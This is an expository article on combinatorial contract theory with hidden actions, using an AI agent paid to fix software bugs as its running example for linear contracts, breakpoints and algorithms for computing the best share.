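# Combinatorial contracts with hidden actions as a model of delegating tasks to AI agents

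## Paying for results when the work cannot be seen

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how to pay for work that the payer cannot watch. A combinatorial contract covers a job made up of many separate actions, where the worker can choose any combination of them. Dütting, Ezra and colleagues introduced the model in *Combinatorial Contracts* (2021) and looked for a way to compute the best payment in reasonable time. The same problem comes up when a firm hands work to an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

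Suppose the task is to fix a bug in the firm's software. The AI agent can read the error logs, reproduce the fault, run the existing tests, write new ones or rewrite the whole module. Each step has a cost, mostly for computing time. The firm receives a patch and soon learns whether the bug is gone, but not which steps the agent took, because checking them is either impossible or not worth the effort.

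The firm is the *principal*, which delegates the task, benefits from the result and offers the payment. The *agent* does the task and bears its cost. In AI delegation, the agent may be the company that runs the system, which pays the computing bill and decides how much computing to use on this bug. The agent may also be the AI model itself, in which case it is much less obvious what counts as a payment or a cost.

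The agent's steps are *hidden actions*. The principal cannot observe them, so it cannot pay for them directly. The agent therefore has an incentive to do less than the principal wants, or to do something else, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. A flat fee makes this worse, because the agent collects the same sum for a careless patch as for a careful one. Pricing by the token (a fragment of text) does not help much. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) observe in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* that AI providers usually charge by the token or by subscription, and contrast this with payment for performance.

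The basic theory of moral hazard, or hidden action, assumes that the principal knows exactly what the agent is capable of and is uncertain only about what it did. A firm that cannot tell a strong model from a weak one has a different problem, a hidden *type*, which economists study as adverse selection, with auctions as the standard example.

The principal first announces a *contract*, a rule that sets the agent's payment for each outcome the principal can observe. If the agent accepts, it takes an action. The outcome depends on that action and partly on chance, and the principal pays what the contract specifies. Payments can only go from the principal to the agent, a condition called *limited liability*, so the principal can withhold a bonus but cannot fine the agent.

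### The classic model: one action

*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) gave the problem one of its standard forms. Its example is similar to a bug fix. A repairman chooses how much effort to put into a machine, and his effort determines how long the machine is expected to run before it breaks down. The owner sees only how long it runs. In Holmstrom's numerical example, the repairman puts in half as much effort under the best contract as he would if the owner could observe his effort.

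The difficulty in Holmstrom's example comes from the repairman's dislike of risk, because pay that depends on breakdowns exposes him to bad luck as well as to the results of his own idleness. Later work in computer science mostly assumes that the agent is *risk-neutral*, meaning that it cares only about its average payoff, and adds limited liability. *Algorithmic Contract Theory* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) explains that without risk aversion or a constraint such as limited liability, the principal could sell the project to the agent for a price equal to the largest achievable *welfare*, which is reward minus cost. The agent would then keep the whole reward, choose the best action and break even. But it would have to put up the money and carry all the risk, which limited liability rules out.

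In the classic model, the agent picks one of n actions. Action i costs the agent cᵢ and leads to outcome j, one of m possible outcomes, with probability qᵢⱼ. Outcome j is worth rⱼ to the principal, who promises to pay tⱼ ≥ 0 if it occurs. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected payment minus cost. One of the actions is to do nothing at no cost, so the agent never expects to lose by accepting the contract.

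Many earlier analyses had replaced the agent's full comparison with a condition that its utility be stationary at the chosen action, a shortcut that James Mirrlees had shown to be invalid in general. Hart and Grossman (1983), in *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*, proceeded differently. They fixed an action and looked for the best way to get the agent to take it, which turns out to be a convex programming problem. For a risk-neutral agent with limited liability the programme is linear, and for action i it reads:

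minimise Σⱼ qᵢⱼtⱼ

subject to Σⱼ qᵢⱼtⱼ − cᵢ ≥ Σⱼ qₖⱼtⱼ − cₖ for every other action k, and tⱼ ≥ 0 for every outcome j.

The first line is the expected payment. The constraints require that the agent like action i at least as well as each alternative, and that no payment be negative. Solving one programme per action gives the minimum expected payment needed to obtain each action. The principal subtracts this payment from the action's expected reward and chooses the action with the largest difference.

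The numbers in an example from the 2026 survey fit the bug fix well enough. The agent can do nothing, write a quick patch, or trace the fault to its cause.

| Action | No usable patch (worth 0) | Crash stops, cause remains (worth 1) | Lasting repair (worth 7) | Cost to agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quick patch | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Trace the cause | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 2 |

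The quick patch has an expected reward of 4. The principal can get the agent to choose it by promising 2 for a partial repair, which stops the crash but leaves the cause. The expected payment is 1, exactly the patch's cost to the agent, so the principal keeps 3. Tracing the cause has an expected reward of 6. To get the agent to do this, the principal must pay at least 3 more for a lasting repair than for a partial one, because with any smaller gap the agent would be better off choosing the quick patch. The cheapest contract therefore pays 3 for a lasting repair and nothing otherwise. Its expected payment is 5/6 × 3 = 2.5, which leaves the principal with 3.5, the most it can get.

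The agent's cost in that case is only 2, so it gains 0.5. The firm cannot recover this amount, because a quick patch also produces a lasting repair half the time, so a bonus for lasting repairs also rewards an agent that only patches. If the firm could sell the project to the agent instead, it would charge 4, the full welfare from tracing the cause, and keep the 0.5 itself.

Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Katz showed in 1991 that payments on outcomes cannot induce an action if some mixture of the other actions produces the same distribution of outcomes at a lower average cost to the agent. For example, if a careful security review adds work without changing the chances of the three outcomes in the table, no bonus tied to those outcomes will get the agent to do it.

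All of this is easy to compute. There are n linear programmes, each with m variables and n − 1 incentive constraints, and standard methods solve them all in *polynomial time*, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n and m.

### From one action to any set of actions

But fixing a bug, like other real jobs, involves several actions. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published an influential model of multi-tasking in which the agent divides its effort among tasks in continuous amounts. Dütting and colleagues made the choice discrete, so the agent either takes each action or does not.

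One could fit this into the classic model by treating every subset of the actions as a single action. This would give the correct answer but take too long when there are many actions, because n actions have 2ⁿ subsets and the method solves one linear programme per subset, each comparing that subset with all the others. Three actions require 8 programmes, twenty require 1,048,576, and fifty require more than a quadrillion. An AI agent working on a large codebase may well have more than fifty possible actions, and even writing down the success probability of every subset would then be infeasible. Treating subsets as unrelated actions also discards what is known about how the actions combine, for instance that a second round of testing usually adds less than the first.

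The 2021 model keeps that structure. Its ingredients are these:

- a set A of n actions, from which the agent chooses any subset S;
- a cost c(a) > 0 for each action, with c(S) the sum of the costs of the actions in S;
- two outcomes, success and failure, with success worth 1 to the principal and failure worth 0;
- a *reward function* f(S), the probability of success when the agent takes S. Doing nothing gives f(∅) = 0, and extra actions never lower f.

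Since success is worth 1, f(S) is also the principal's expected reward. The principal promises the agent a share α of that reward, a number between 0 and 1. The agent's expected utility from S is then αf(S) − c(S), and a set that maximises it is a *best response*. The principal keeps (1 − α)f(S), where S is the set the agent chose. A larger share may lead the agent to choose a better set of actions, but it leaves the principal with a smaller fraction of the reward. The costs are added up mainly for convenience, and *Approximating Combinatorial Contracts with Arbitrary Costs* (Deng, Li and Liu, 2026) states the same model with a cost function c(S) of any shape.

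Dütting and colleagues illustrate their model with three actions, which we can call reading the logs, running the tests and rewriting the module. Either of the first two alone succeeds with probability 0.3, and together they succeed with probability 0.5. Rewriting succeeds with probability 0.6, whatever else the agent does. The first two cost 0.1 each and rewriting costs 0.3. At a share of one half, reading the logs or running the tests alone earns the agent 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.05. Doing both also earns 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.05, while rewriting alone earns 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0. The paper's list of best responses at this share omits doing both, apparently by mistake.

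So the agent is indifferent between doing one step and doing both, but the principal keeps 0.25 if the agent does both and only 0.15 if it does one. In the model, the agent breaks such ties in the principal's favour. This assumption makes little difference, because the principal can always break the tie by offering a slightly larger share. At α = 0.51 the agent strictly prefers to do both, and the principal still keeps 0.245.

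### Why a single number describes the contract

With two outcomes, a contract could specify two payments, t(1) for success and t(0) for failure. Dütting and colleagues observe that the principal never gains by paying for failure, even as a reward for an honest attempt.

If the agent takes S, its expected utility is t(0) + f(S)·(t(1) − t(0)) − c(S). The first term does not depend on S, so the payments affect the agent's choice only through the gap between them. If success pays at least as much as failure, the principal can lower both payments by t(0), so that failure pays nothing and success pays the old gap. The agent ranks all sets of actions as before and makes the same choice, and the principal saves t(0) whether or not the project succeeds. If failure pays more than success, every action costs the agent money and none raises its expected pay, so it does nothing, and the principal would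 have done at least as well by offering no payment.

Either way, some contract with t(0) = 0 is at least as good as the one the principal started with. That leaves only the payment for success, which equals the share α because success is worth 1. A share above 1 would lose the principal money whenever the project succeeded. Because the contract reduces to a single share, papers on the model use *linear contracts*, in which the agent receives a fixed fraction of the principal's reward. With two outcomes, the best linear contract is the best contract of any kind, but this is not true in general with three or more. Limited liability binds at t(0) = 0, since a principal free to impose fines would push the payment for failure below zero while keeping the gap between the two payments the same.

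A flat fee for trying is wasted money in this model, but that conclusion depends on the agent being risk-neutral. Holmstrom's repairman, who dislikes risk, would value being paid something even when the machine breaks down, and the owner might benefit from offering that.

### How actions combine

How hard it is to find the best α depends mostly on the shape of f. We can describe that shape using the *marginal contribution* of an action j to a set S, written f(j | S) = f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S), which is the increase in the chance of success when the agent adds j to the actions in S. Three classes of function come up often.

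- f is *additive* if each action contributes the same amount whatever else the agent does, so that f(S) is a sum of separate contributions. In the bug fix: the fault has exactly one of several possible causes, and each action checks and repairs one of them.
- f is *submodular* if an action never contributes more to a larger set than to a smaller one contained in it: f(j | T) ≤ f(j | S) whenever S ⊆ T and j is not in T. In the bug fix: two test suites catch many of the same errors, so the second adds less once the agent has run the first.
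- f is *supermodular* if the inequality runs the other way, f(j | T) ≥ f(j | S). In the bug fix: writing a patch achieves little unless the agent has also reproduced the fault.

Submodular functions describe actions that are substitutes, and supermodular functions describe actions that are complements. Additive functions satisfy both definitions. The function in the earlier example is submodular. Running the tests adds 0.3 on its own, 0.2 after reading the logs, and nothing after a rewrite. An actual bug fix probably mixes the two patterns, since reproducing the fault and patching it are complements, while two rounds of testing are substitutes. The theory is most useful when one pattern holds throughout.

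An algorithm also needs access to f, but a full table of f has 2ⁿ entries. Researchers therefore let the algorithm query an *oracle*, a black box that answers instantly, and count the queries. In a *value query*, the algorithm submits a set S and receives f(S). In the bug-fix example, this could be how often a patch succeeds when the agent only reads the logs and runs the tests. In a *demand query*, the algorithm submits a price for each action and receives a set S that maximises f(S) minus the total price of its actions. The term comes from auction theory, where a buyer sees a price for each item and chooses the bundle they prefer at those prices.

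The agent faces the same problem as the shopper. Dividing its utility αf(S) − c(S) by α gives f(S) − c(S)/α, so its best response is the answer to a demand query in which each action's price is its cost divided by α. If the agent's share α is one half, each price is twice the action's actual cost. This link let contract theorists use two decades of results about auctions. Demand queries are more powerful than value queries. *Combinatorial Contract Design* (Feldman, 2025) notes that a modest number of demand queries can replace a value query, but that under standard assumptions of complexity theory, no modest number of value queries can answer a demand query for many natural classes of function.

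These queries describe what the principal, or an algorithm working for it, knows before the job starts: how likely each set of actions is to succeed and what each would cost. They don't reveal what the agent did. That is a lot to know about a human contractor, and perhaps even more to know about an AI system released last month. In their 2026 survey, Dütting and colleagues list this reliance on exact knowledge as a drawback of optimal contracts in the classic model too.

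### The history of the field

The computational study of contracts began with teams. In 2006 Moshe Babaioff, Michal Feldman and Noam Nisan introduced *combinatorial agency*, in which a principal pays several agents, each agent secretly decides whether to make an effort, and the result depends on which agents do. Their work generalised an earlier study of hidden action in networks, where data pass along a chain of relays. The number of possibilities grows much as it does in the later model, since k agents with two choices each have 2ᵏ joint choices. The incentives differ because a team contract must give every member a reason to work given what the others are doing, which leads to the study of equilibria, while a single agent just picks the set of actions it likes best. Dütting and colleagues suggest that the earlier papers also missed the connection to demand queries because they focused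 on many agents.

The subject stayed small for some years. Feldman singles out two early contributions during this period. Chien-Ju Ho, Aleksandrs Slivkins and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan worked on learning good contracts in crowdsourcing markets. Dütting, Tim Roughgarden and Inbal Talgam-Cohen studied in a 2019 paper how much a principal loses by using a simple linear contract in the classic model. The combinatorial model relies on that paper's geometric picture of linear contracts. *Combinatorial Contracts* appeared at a computer science conference in 2021 and in a journal in 2025.

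Surveys came next. Dütting and colleagues published one in December 2024 that is about two hundred pages long and covers the whole field, including agents with hidden types and contracts learned from data. Feldman's, from October 2025, covers only combinatorial contracts, and the short introduction of 2026 is for computer scientists new to the subject. The motivating examples also changed. In 2021 they were crowdsourcing platforms, online labour markets and online marketing; by 2026 they included a brand deciding how to pay an AI agent for a marketing campaign. A historical review, *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), treats combinatorial agency as the start of the computational branch of contract theory and the 2024 survey as the work that codified it.

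*Equal-Pay Contracts* (2026) describes two new variants of the model. In the first, the agent acts step by step and sees intermediate results. In the second, the principal pays to inspect some of the work before deciding whether to pay for it.

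## How the agent's choice of actions changes with its share

To pick the best share, the principal needs to know what the agent would do at every share it might offer. The agent's choice changes at only finitely many shares between 0 and 1. Unless paying nothing is best, the best share is one of these.

An example in Feldman's survey has three actions and an additive reward function. Applied to the bug fix, suppose the fault has exactly one of three causes: a wrong setting (probability 0.3), an outdated library (0.2) or a flaw in the module itself (0.5). Correcting the settings costs the agent 0.1, updating the library costs 0.1, and rewriting the module costs 0.4. Each step removes only its own cause, so the agent must take all three to be certain of fixing the bug, at a total cost of 0.6. The agent commits to a set of steps before learning whether any of them works.

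### Prices that fall as the share rises

The agent chooses like a shopper who faces a price of c(a)/α for each action a. At a share of 1/4, the three prices are 0.4, 0.4 and 1.6. Each is more than the action adds to the chance of success, so the agent does nothing. At a share of 1/2, the prices are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8. Correcting the settings adds 0.3, which is more than its price, updating the library adds exactly its price of 0.2, and the rewrite still adds less than its price. At a share of 1, the prices equal the costs, and the agent takes all three actions.

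*Combinatorial Contracts Through Demand Types* (Baldwin, Dütting and colleagues, 2026) represents this as a ray through the space of prices. As α rises from 0 to 1, all prices fall in proportion, from infinity down to the actual costs. The space is divided into regions, one for each set of actions that a shopper might want, and the agent switches to a different set when the ray crosses a border. In the additive example, a shopper wants the settings corrected whenever the price of that action is at most 0.3, whatever the other prices are. That price is 0.1/α, so the ray reaches this border at α = 1/3. It reaches the border for the library update at α = 0.1/0.2 = 1/2 and the one for the rewrite at α = 0.4/0.5 = 4/5.

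When several sets of actions tie for best, a demand query can return any of them, not necessarily the one the principal prefers. *On Supermodular Contracts and Dense Subgraphs* (Deo-Campo Vuong, Dughmi and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by raising the share infinitesimally before making the query.

### The upper envelope

With an additive reward function, each action has its own threshold. This is no longer true when actions overlap or depend on each other, so a picture that works for any reward function is useful. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen drew this picture in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) for an agent that picks a single action from a list.

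For a fixed set of actions S, the agent's utility, αf(S) − c(S), is a straight line in α. At α = 0, the agent gets no pay and its utility is −c(S). The line has slope f(S) and reaches f(S) − c(S), the welfare from S, at α = 1. A higher cost lowers the line's starting point, and a higher chance of success makes the line steeper.

Our three actions give eight sets and so eight lines. At each share the agent chooses the set whose line is highest there. Joining up these highest points produces the *upper envelope*, a chain of straight segments that gets steeper from left to right. In the example it runs as follows:

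- from 0 to 1/3 it is flat at zero, and the agent does nothing;
- from 1/3 to 1/2 it follows 0.3α − 0.1, and the agent corrects the settings;
- from 1/2 to 4/5 it follows 0.5α − 0.2, and the agent also updates the library;
- from 4/5 to 1 it follows α − 0.6, and the agent takes all three steps.

The other four lines are never the highest. For instance, rewriting the module alone gives the agent 0.5α − 0.4, which is 0.2 less than it gets from correcting the settings and updating the library, because those two actions together have the same chance of success at half the cost.

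The corners of the envelope are the *breakpoints*, which most papers call critical values. If the agent switches from S′ to S at some share α, the two sets must give it the same utility there:

αf(S) − c(S) = αf(S′) − c(S′), so α = (c(S) − c(S′)) / (f(S) − f(S′)).

A breakpoint is therefore the extra cost per unit of extra success. For the last switch in the example, this is (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.5) = 4/5. One passage in Feldman's survey inverts the fraction, which would give 5/4 here, a share above 1 that no principal would offer. The survey's algorithm uses the correct fraction.

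### Reward and cost rise together

The agent's choices in the example become more effective and more expensive as its share grows. This happens with every reward function and every cost function, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let α < β be two shares, and let the agent choose S at α and T at β. Since each choice is the best one at its own share,

αf(S) − c(S) ≥ αf(T) − c(T)

βf(T) − c(T) ≥ βf(S) − c(S).

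Adding the two inequalities cancels the costs and leaves (β − α)(f(T) − f(S)) ≥ 0. Since β is larger than α, f(T) is at least f(S). Rearranging the inequality for α gives c(T) − c(S) ≥ α(f(T) − f(S)) ≥ 0, so T costs at least as much as S. *Combinatorial Contracts Beyond Gross Substitutes* (Dütting, Feldman and Gal Tzur, 2023) shows that both increases are strict if S and T differ and the agent breaks ties consistently.

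Welfare also never falls as the share rises. The inequality for β rearranges to c(T) − c(S) ≤ β(f(T) − f(S)), and β is at most 1, so the extra cost never exceeds the extra reward. At a share of 1, the agent's utility equals welfare, so the agent chooses a set that maximizes welfare.

A bigger share can raise both reward and cost by leading the agent to replace its old actions rather than add to them. In the previous section's example with overlapping actions, an agent with a share just below 1 reads the logs and runs the tests, with a success chance of 0.5 at a cost of 0.2. At a share of exactly 1, it drops both and rewrites the module, with a success chance of 0.6 at a cost of 0.3.

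### Why the best share is a breakpoint

Between two neighbouring breakpoints the agent's choice S stays the same, so the principal's payoff is (1 − α)f(S) with f(S) constant. Raising α within that range gives the agent a larger share without changing its actions. The principal therefore does best at the left end of the range, the lowest share at which the agent chooses S. This means the principal only needs to check the breakpoints and zero, which covers the case where no payment is worthwhile.

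| Share | What the agent does | Chance of success | Cost | Welfare | Principal's payoff at the left end | Agent's payoff at the left end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | Corrects the settings | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1/2 to 4/5 | Also updates the library | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 4/5 to 1 | Also rewrites the module | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

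The best share is 1/2, which gives the principal 0.25. Plotted against α, the principal's payoff has a sawtooth shape. It jumps from 0 to 0.20 at 1/3, falls to 0.15, jumps to 0.25 at 1/2, falls to 0.10, jumps to 0.20 at 4/5 and then falls to zero. The agent's payoff follows the upper envelope, which is continuous and never falls. Because of the jumps, the principal cannot rely on adjusting the share in small steps until its payoff stops improving. A firm that begins at 0.45 and tries 0.46 will see its payoff fall and conclude that it should pay less, even though the best share is higher.

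At the best share, the agent leaves the module alone. The bug remains half the time, although a rewrite would add 0.5 to the chance of success at a cost of 0.4. The maximum welfare is 0.4, of which the principal gets 0.25 and the agent 0.05. The remaining 0.10 is lost because nobody rewrites the module. The agent's 0.05 comes entirely from the settings, which it would have corrected for a share of 1/3. Because its share is 1/2, it gains 0.3 × (1/2 − 1/3) = 0.05.

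Paying a share of 4/5 would recover the missing 0.10, all of which would go to the principal, because the agent is indifferent at a breakpoint and gains nothing from the switch itself. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* uses this fact to bound the loss from linear contracts. But the higher share applies to every success, including those the agent was already delivering for 1/2. The principal's payoff from the settings and the library together would drop from 0.25 to 0.10, and this loss of 0.15 would exceed the 0.10 gained.

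The firm would like to pay a share of 4/5 for a rewrite and less for the cheaper steps, but it can't because a fixed bug looks the same whichever step fixed it. A rewrite raises welfare whenever it costs less than 0.5. If it costs x, the firm has to offer a share of x/0.5 and keeps 1 − 2x, which is more than the 0.25 it gets without a rewrite only if x is below 0.375. So the firm will not pay for a rewrite that costs between 0.375 and 0.5, even though it would raise welfare.

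### Listing all the breakpoints

With three actions we could find the breakpoints by comparing all eight lines, but with fifty there are too many lines to compare, so we need a way to find the corners of the envelope without looking at every set. Eisner and Severance (1976) devised one in *Mathematical techniques for efficient record segmentation in large shared databases*, where they used it to decide how to split up database records. It needs only a *best-response oracle*, which takes a share and returns the agent's choice.

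The procedure starts with the shares 0 and 1. For any pair of shares L < R, it does the following:

1. Find the agent's choices at L and at R. If they are the same, there is no breakpoint between the two shares, and this branch ends.
2. Otherwise, calculate the share M at which the lines for the two choices cross.
3. Find the agent's choice at M. If it is the same as at R, then M is the only breakpoint between L and R. Record it and end the branch.
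4. If the agent chooses some other set at M, repeat the procedure on the pair L and M and on the pair M and R.

If the lines for the two end sets are neighbours on the envelope, they meet at a corner, and no other line is higher there. If other sets' lines come between them, the envelope is above the point where the two lines cross, so the oracle returns a new set. Every query after the first two therefore either confirms a breakpoint or finds a new set.

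On the bug fix, it takes seven queries:

| Share queried | Where it comes from | Agent's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left end | Nothing | Starting set |
| 1 | Right end | All three steps | Starting set |
| 0.6 | "Nothing" crosses "all three": 0.6/1 | Settings and library | New set |
| 0.4 | "Nothing" crosses "settings and library": 0.2/0.5 | Settings | New set |
| 1/3 | "Nothing" crosses "settings": 0.1/0.3 | Settings | Breakpoint |
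| 1/2 | "Settings" crosses "settings and library": 0.1/0.2 | Settings and library | Breakpoint |
| 4/5 | "Settings and library" crosses "all three": 0.4/0.5 | All three steps | Breakpoint |

Tie-breaking matters in step 3. At M the agent is indifferent between the sets chosen at L and R, and it picks the one with the higher reward, which is always the one from R. The pseudocode in Feldman's survey compares the choice at M with the choice at L, which is evidently a misprint and would keep the algorithm from ever stopping.

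The procedure needs 2k + 1 queries to find k breakpoints, however many sets there are: two for the ends, k to confirm the breakpoints and k − 1 to discover the sets in between. With three breakpoints and eight sets, that is seven queries, which is hardly a saving. An additive job with fifty actions has more than a quadrillion sets but at most fifty breakpoints, one per action, so 101 queries are enough.

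According to *A Survey of Exact and Approximation Algorithms for Linear-Parametric Optimization Problems* (2025), the method can serve as a general algorithm for optimisation problems with a single parameter, and researchers working on problems with several objectives independently developed the same strategy. Dan Gusfield used it in 1980 for sensitivity analysis, the study of how an optimal solution changes as the data change. Two groups applied it to contracts at about the same time in 2023. Dütting and colleagues recognised it as the Eisner–Severance technique, while Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues presented it as their own divide-and-conquer algorithm.

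In the 2021 paper, Dütting and colleagues found each next breakpoint by repeatedly halving an interval of shares. If the rewards and costs are numbers with b binary digits, this takes up to 2b + 1 queries per breakpoint, or up to 41 at twenty digits. The newer method that replaced it takes about two, regardless of the number of digits.

### Two conditions for a fast algorithm

Once the breakpoints are known, the rest is simple. For each breakpoint α, calculate (1 − α)f(S) for the set S that the agent chooses there, and keep the share that gives the largest value. This leads to a general theorem. For any class of reward functions, an algorithm can compute the best contract exactly, in time polynomial in the number of actions n and using only value queries, if

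- the number of breakpoints is at most polynomial in n, and
- a polynomial-time algorithm with value queries can find the agent's best response to any given share.

The result in the 2021 paper also required a fast way to get from one breakpoint to the next. Dütting and colleagues showed in 2023 that this requirement follows from the other two, because the Eisner–Severance procedure finds every breakpoint using only best responses. Their proof also covers cases where the cost of a set of actions isn't the sum of their individual costs, as when two steps share the work of setting up a test environment.

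Additive rewards meet both conditions. Each action has one breakpoint, and the agent finds its best response by checking the actions one at a time. Other reward functions can fail either condition, and some have a breakpoint for every non-empty set of actions. The theorem doesn't prove that such cases are hard, because another algorithm might find the best share without listing all the breakpoints. But Baldwin and colleagues report that listing them is the only known technique for computing exact contracts efficiently in this model.

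The condition on best responses also matters to the agent, because the model assumes that the agent always picks the set of actions that is best for it. If no fast algorithm can find that set, a real agent may not find it either, and the principal could wrongly predict what the agent will do at a given share even if every number in the contract is right.

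## Projects for which the best share can be computed exactly

The steps of a real job usually overlap or depend on each other, so few jobs have additive rewards. Since 2021, researchers have found several wider classes of reward function that also have few breakpoints and make the agent's best response easy to compute. These two conditions allow a fast exact algorithm.

### Gross substitutes

The main result of Dütting and colleagues in 2021 was for *gross substitutes*, a class of functions that the economists Alexander Kelso and Vincent Crawford introduced in a 1982 paper on job matching. A function f is gross substitutes if, whenever some actions become more expensive and the others keep their prices, the shopper from auction theory can still make a best choice that includes every previously chosen action whose price did not change.

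Every gross-substitutes function is submodular, but some submodular functions are not gross substitutes. One is the overlapping example from the first section, where reading the logs or running the tests alone succeeds with probability 0.3, doing both succeeds with probability 0.5, and a rewrite succeeds with probability 0.6 whatever else the agent does. At prices of 0.1 for the logs, 0.1 for the tests and 0.3 for the rewrite, the shopper is indifferent between buying the logs and tests together and buying the rewrite. If the price of reading the logs then rises slightly, the shopper switches to the rewrite and drops the tests too, though their price has not changed.

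Feldman gives an equivalent definition without prices. The function must be submodular, and for every set S and any three actions i, j and k outside it,

f(i | S) + f({j, k} | S) ≤ max( f(j | S) + f({i, k} | S), f(k | S) + f({i, j} | S) ).

Three actions can be split into a single action and a pair in three ways. The *triplet condition* requires that no split have a higher total than both of the others. With S empty, the totals in the overlapping example are 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 for two of the splits and 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 for the third, so the condition fails.

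A firm would have to verify this condition by reasoning about how the job works, because there are too many cases to check one by one. Fifty steps contain 19,600 triples, and each triple has 2⁴⁷ possible sets S. Additive rewards satisfy the condition, and so do *unit-demand* rewards, where only the best of the chosen actions counts. In software, those actions could be alternative patches of which the firm will use one. The condition also holds if the steps can be split into separate pairs and only steps in the same pair overlap.

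A less obvious case, from the 2023 paper by Dütting and colleagues, has the agent match resources to tasks. For example, a project might have several subtasks, and the agent can assign one AI model to each, using each model at most once. The reward is the total from the best matching among the assignments the agent has chosen. In general, the number of breakpoints can grow faster than any polynomial. But if the cost of an assignment depends only on the model, not the subtask, the problem reduces to one with gross substitutes, and the best share is easy to compute.

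### The greedy best response

With gross substitutes, the agent can find its best response by adding one action at a time. At each step, it computes the gain from every remaining action a, αf(a | S) − c(a), where S is the set chosen so far. This is the extra pay it expects from the action minus the action's cost. It adds the action with the largest gain and stops when every remaining action has a negative gain. To break ties in the principal's favour, it chooses the more costly of two actions with equal gains and accepts an action whose gain is zero.

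The greedy method takes at most n(n + 1)/2 value queries, or 1,275 for fifty actions. It works at every set of prices only if the function is gross substitutes. In the overlapping example at a share of 0.9, an agent using this method would start with the rewrite, which gains it 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.24, compared with 0.17 for either cheap step. It would then stop because nothing adds to a rewrite, even though the two cheap steps together would have earned it 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.25.

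### An action that enters, leaves and returns

With additive rewards, an action that enters the agent's choice stays there at every higher share. With gross substitutes it can leave again, as an example in Feldman's survey shows. We can read it as another bug fix with three possible steps:

- reverting the latest change costs 0.0125 and succeeds with probability 0.25;
- debugging the module costs 0.0375 and succeeds with probability 0.5;
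- upgrading a library costs 0.125 and succeeds with probability 0.25.

Reverting and debugging overlap because both would fix a fault that the latest change introduced into the module. Together they succeed with probability 0.55, which is less than the sum of their separate probabilities, 0.75. The upgrade removes a separate cause and adds 0.25 to the probability of success whichever other steps are taken, so all three steps together succeed with probability 0.8. The three splits in the triplet condition give totals of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.8, so the condition holds.

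As the share rises, the agent first reverts the change, at a share of 0.0125/0.25 = 0.05. Debugging costs 0.025 more than reverting and raises the chance of success by a further 0.25, so the agent switches to debugging at 0.025/0.25 = 0.1. By then the shopper's price for reverting has fallen, but the price for debugging has fallen by more. Once the agent is debugging, reverting as well adds only 0.05 to the chance of success, so it isn't worth its cost until the share reaches 0.0125/0.05 = 0.25. The upgrade follows at 0.125/0.25 = 0.5.

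| Share | What the agent does | Chance of success | Cost | Principal's payoff at the left end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.05 | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | Reverts the change | 0.25 | 0.0125 | 0.2375 |
| 0.1 to 0.25 | Debugs the module | 0.5 | 0.0375 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | Debugs and reverts | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.4125 |
| 0.5 to 1 | Takes all three steps | 0.8 | 0.175 | 0.40 |

The principal does best when it pays the agent a share of 0.1, which leaves the principal with 0.45 and the agent with 0.0125. The three actions produce four breakpoints, one more than is possible with additive rewards.

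### Why there are few breakpoints

Dütting and colleagues showed that the agent's chosen set of actions can change in only two ways as the share rises: one action enters, or a more expensive action replaces a cheaper one. The agent therefore can't cycle through a huge number of sets, even if actions can leave and return.

If the greedy method has no ties to break at a given share, it makes the same decisions at shares slightly below it, so the agent's choice does not change there. Every breakpoint therefore involves a tie. If the tie is between adding an action and stopping, the agent's choices at the breakpoint and just below it differ by that one action. If the tie is between two actions, the choices differ at most by having one in place of the other. The cost of the agent's choice always rises with the share, so as the share increases, a single action can only be added, and a replacement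 must cost more than the action it replaces.

We can bound the number of breakpoints by ranking the actions by cost, from 1 for the cheapest to n for the most expensive, and adding up the ranks of the actions the agent chooses. Both kinds of change raise this sum by at least 1. The sum starts at 0 and cannot exceed 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2, so there are at most n(n + 1)/2 breakpoints. In the example, the sum goes from 0 to 1, 2, 3 and then 6.

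The argument assumes that two ties never occur at the same share. Sufficiently small random changes to the costs remove such coincidences without reducing the number of breakpoints, so the bound holds for all costs. Some gross-substitutes functions have on the order of n² breakpoints, so a much better bound is impossible.

With fifty actions, there are at most 1,275 breakpoints. The procedure that lists them needs at most 2,551 best responses, or about 3.3 million value queries. A computer can easily handle that many if it has a formula for f, but that is far too many if each query requires running an AI agent many times to estimate a success rate.

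### Ultra rewards

Submodular functions leave out jobs in which one step is useless without another. *Ultra Efficient Contracts* (Feldman and Yashin, 2025) showed that some of these jobs are just as tractable. The paper used *ultra* functions, which Andreas Dress and Werner Terhalle defined in 1995 under the name "well-layered".

An ultra function satisfies the triplet condition but need not be submodular. Equivalently, it has an exchange property. If a set S is no larger than a set T, the agent can swap any action that is only in S for some action that is only in T without lowering f(S) + f(T). The gross-substitutes functions are exactly the submodular ultra functions.

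The greedy method needs one change, which is to continue past steps that lose value. Feldman and Yashin illustrate this with two actions that are worthless separately. Suppose a bug fix needs both a patch and a database migration, each with a price of 0.1. Either one alone fails, but both together always succeed. The original method stops at once because the first step would lose 0.1. The new version takes that step, adds the second action and reaches a total gain of 0.8. It keeps adding actions until none are left, which produces one set of each size, and then chooses the best of these sets or the empty set. This works because, with ultra rewards, each set it produces is the best of its size.

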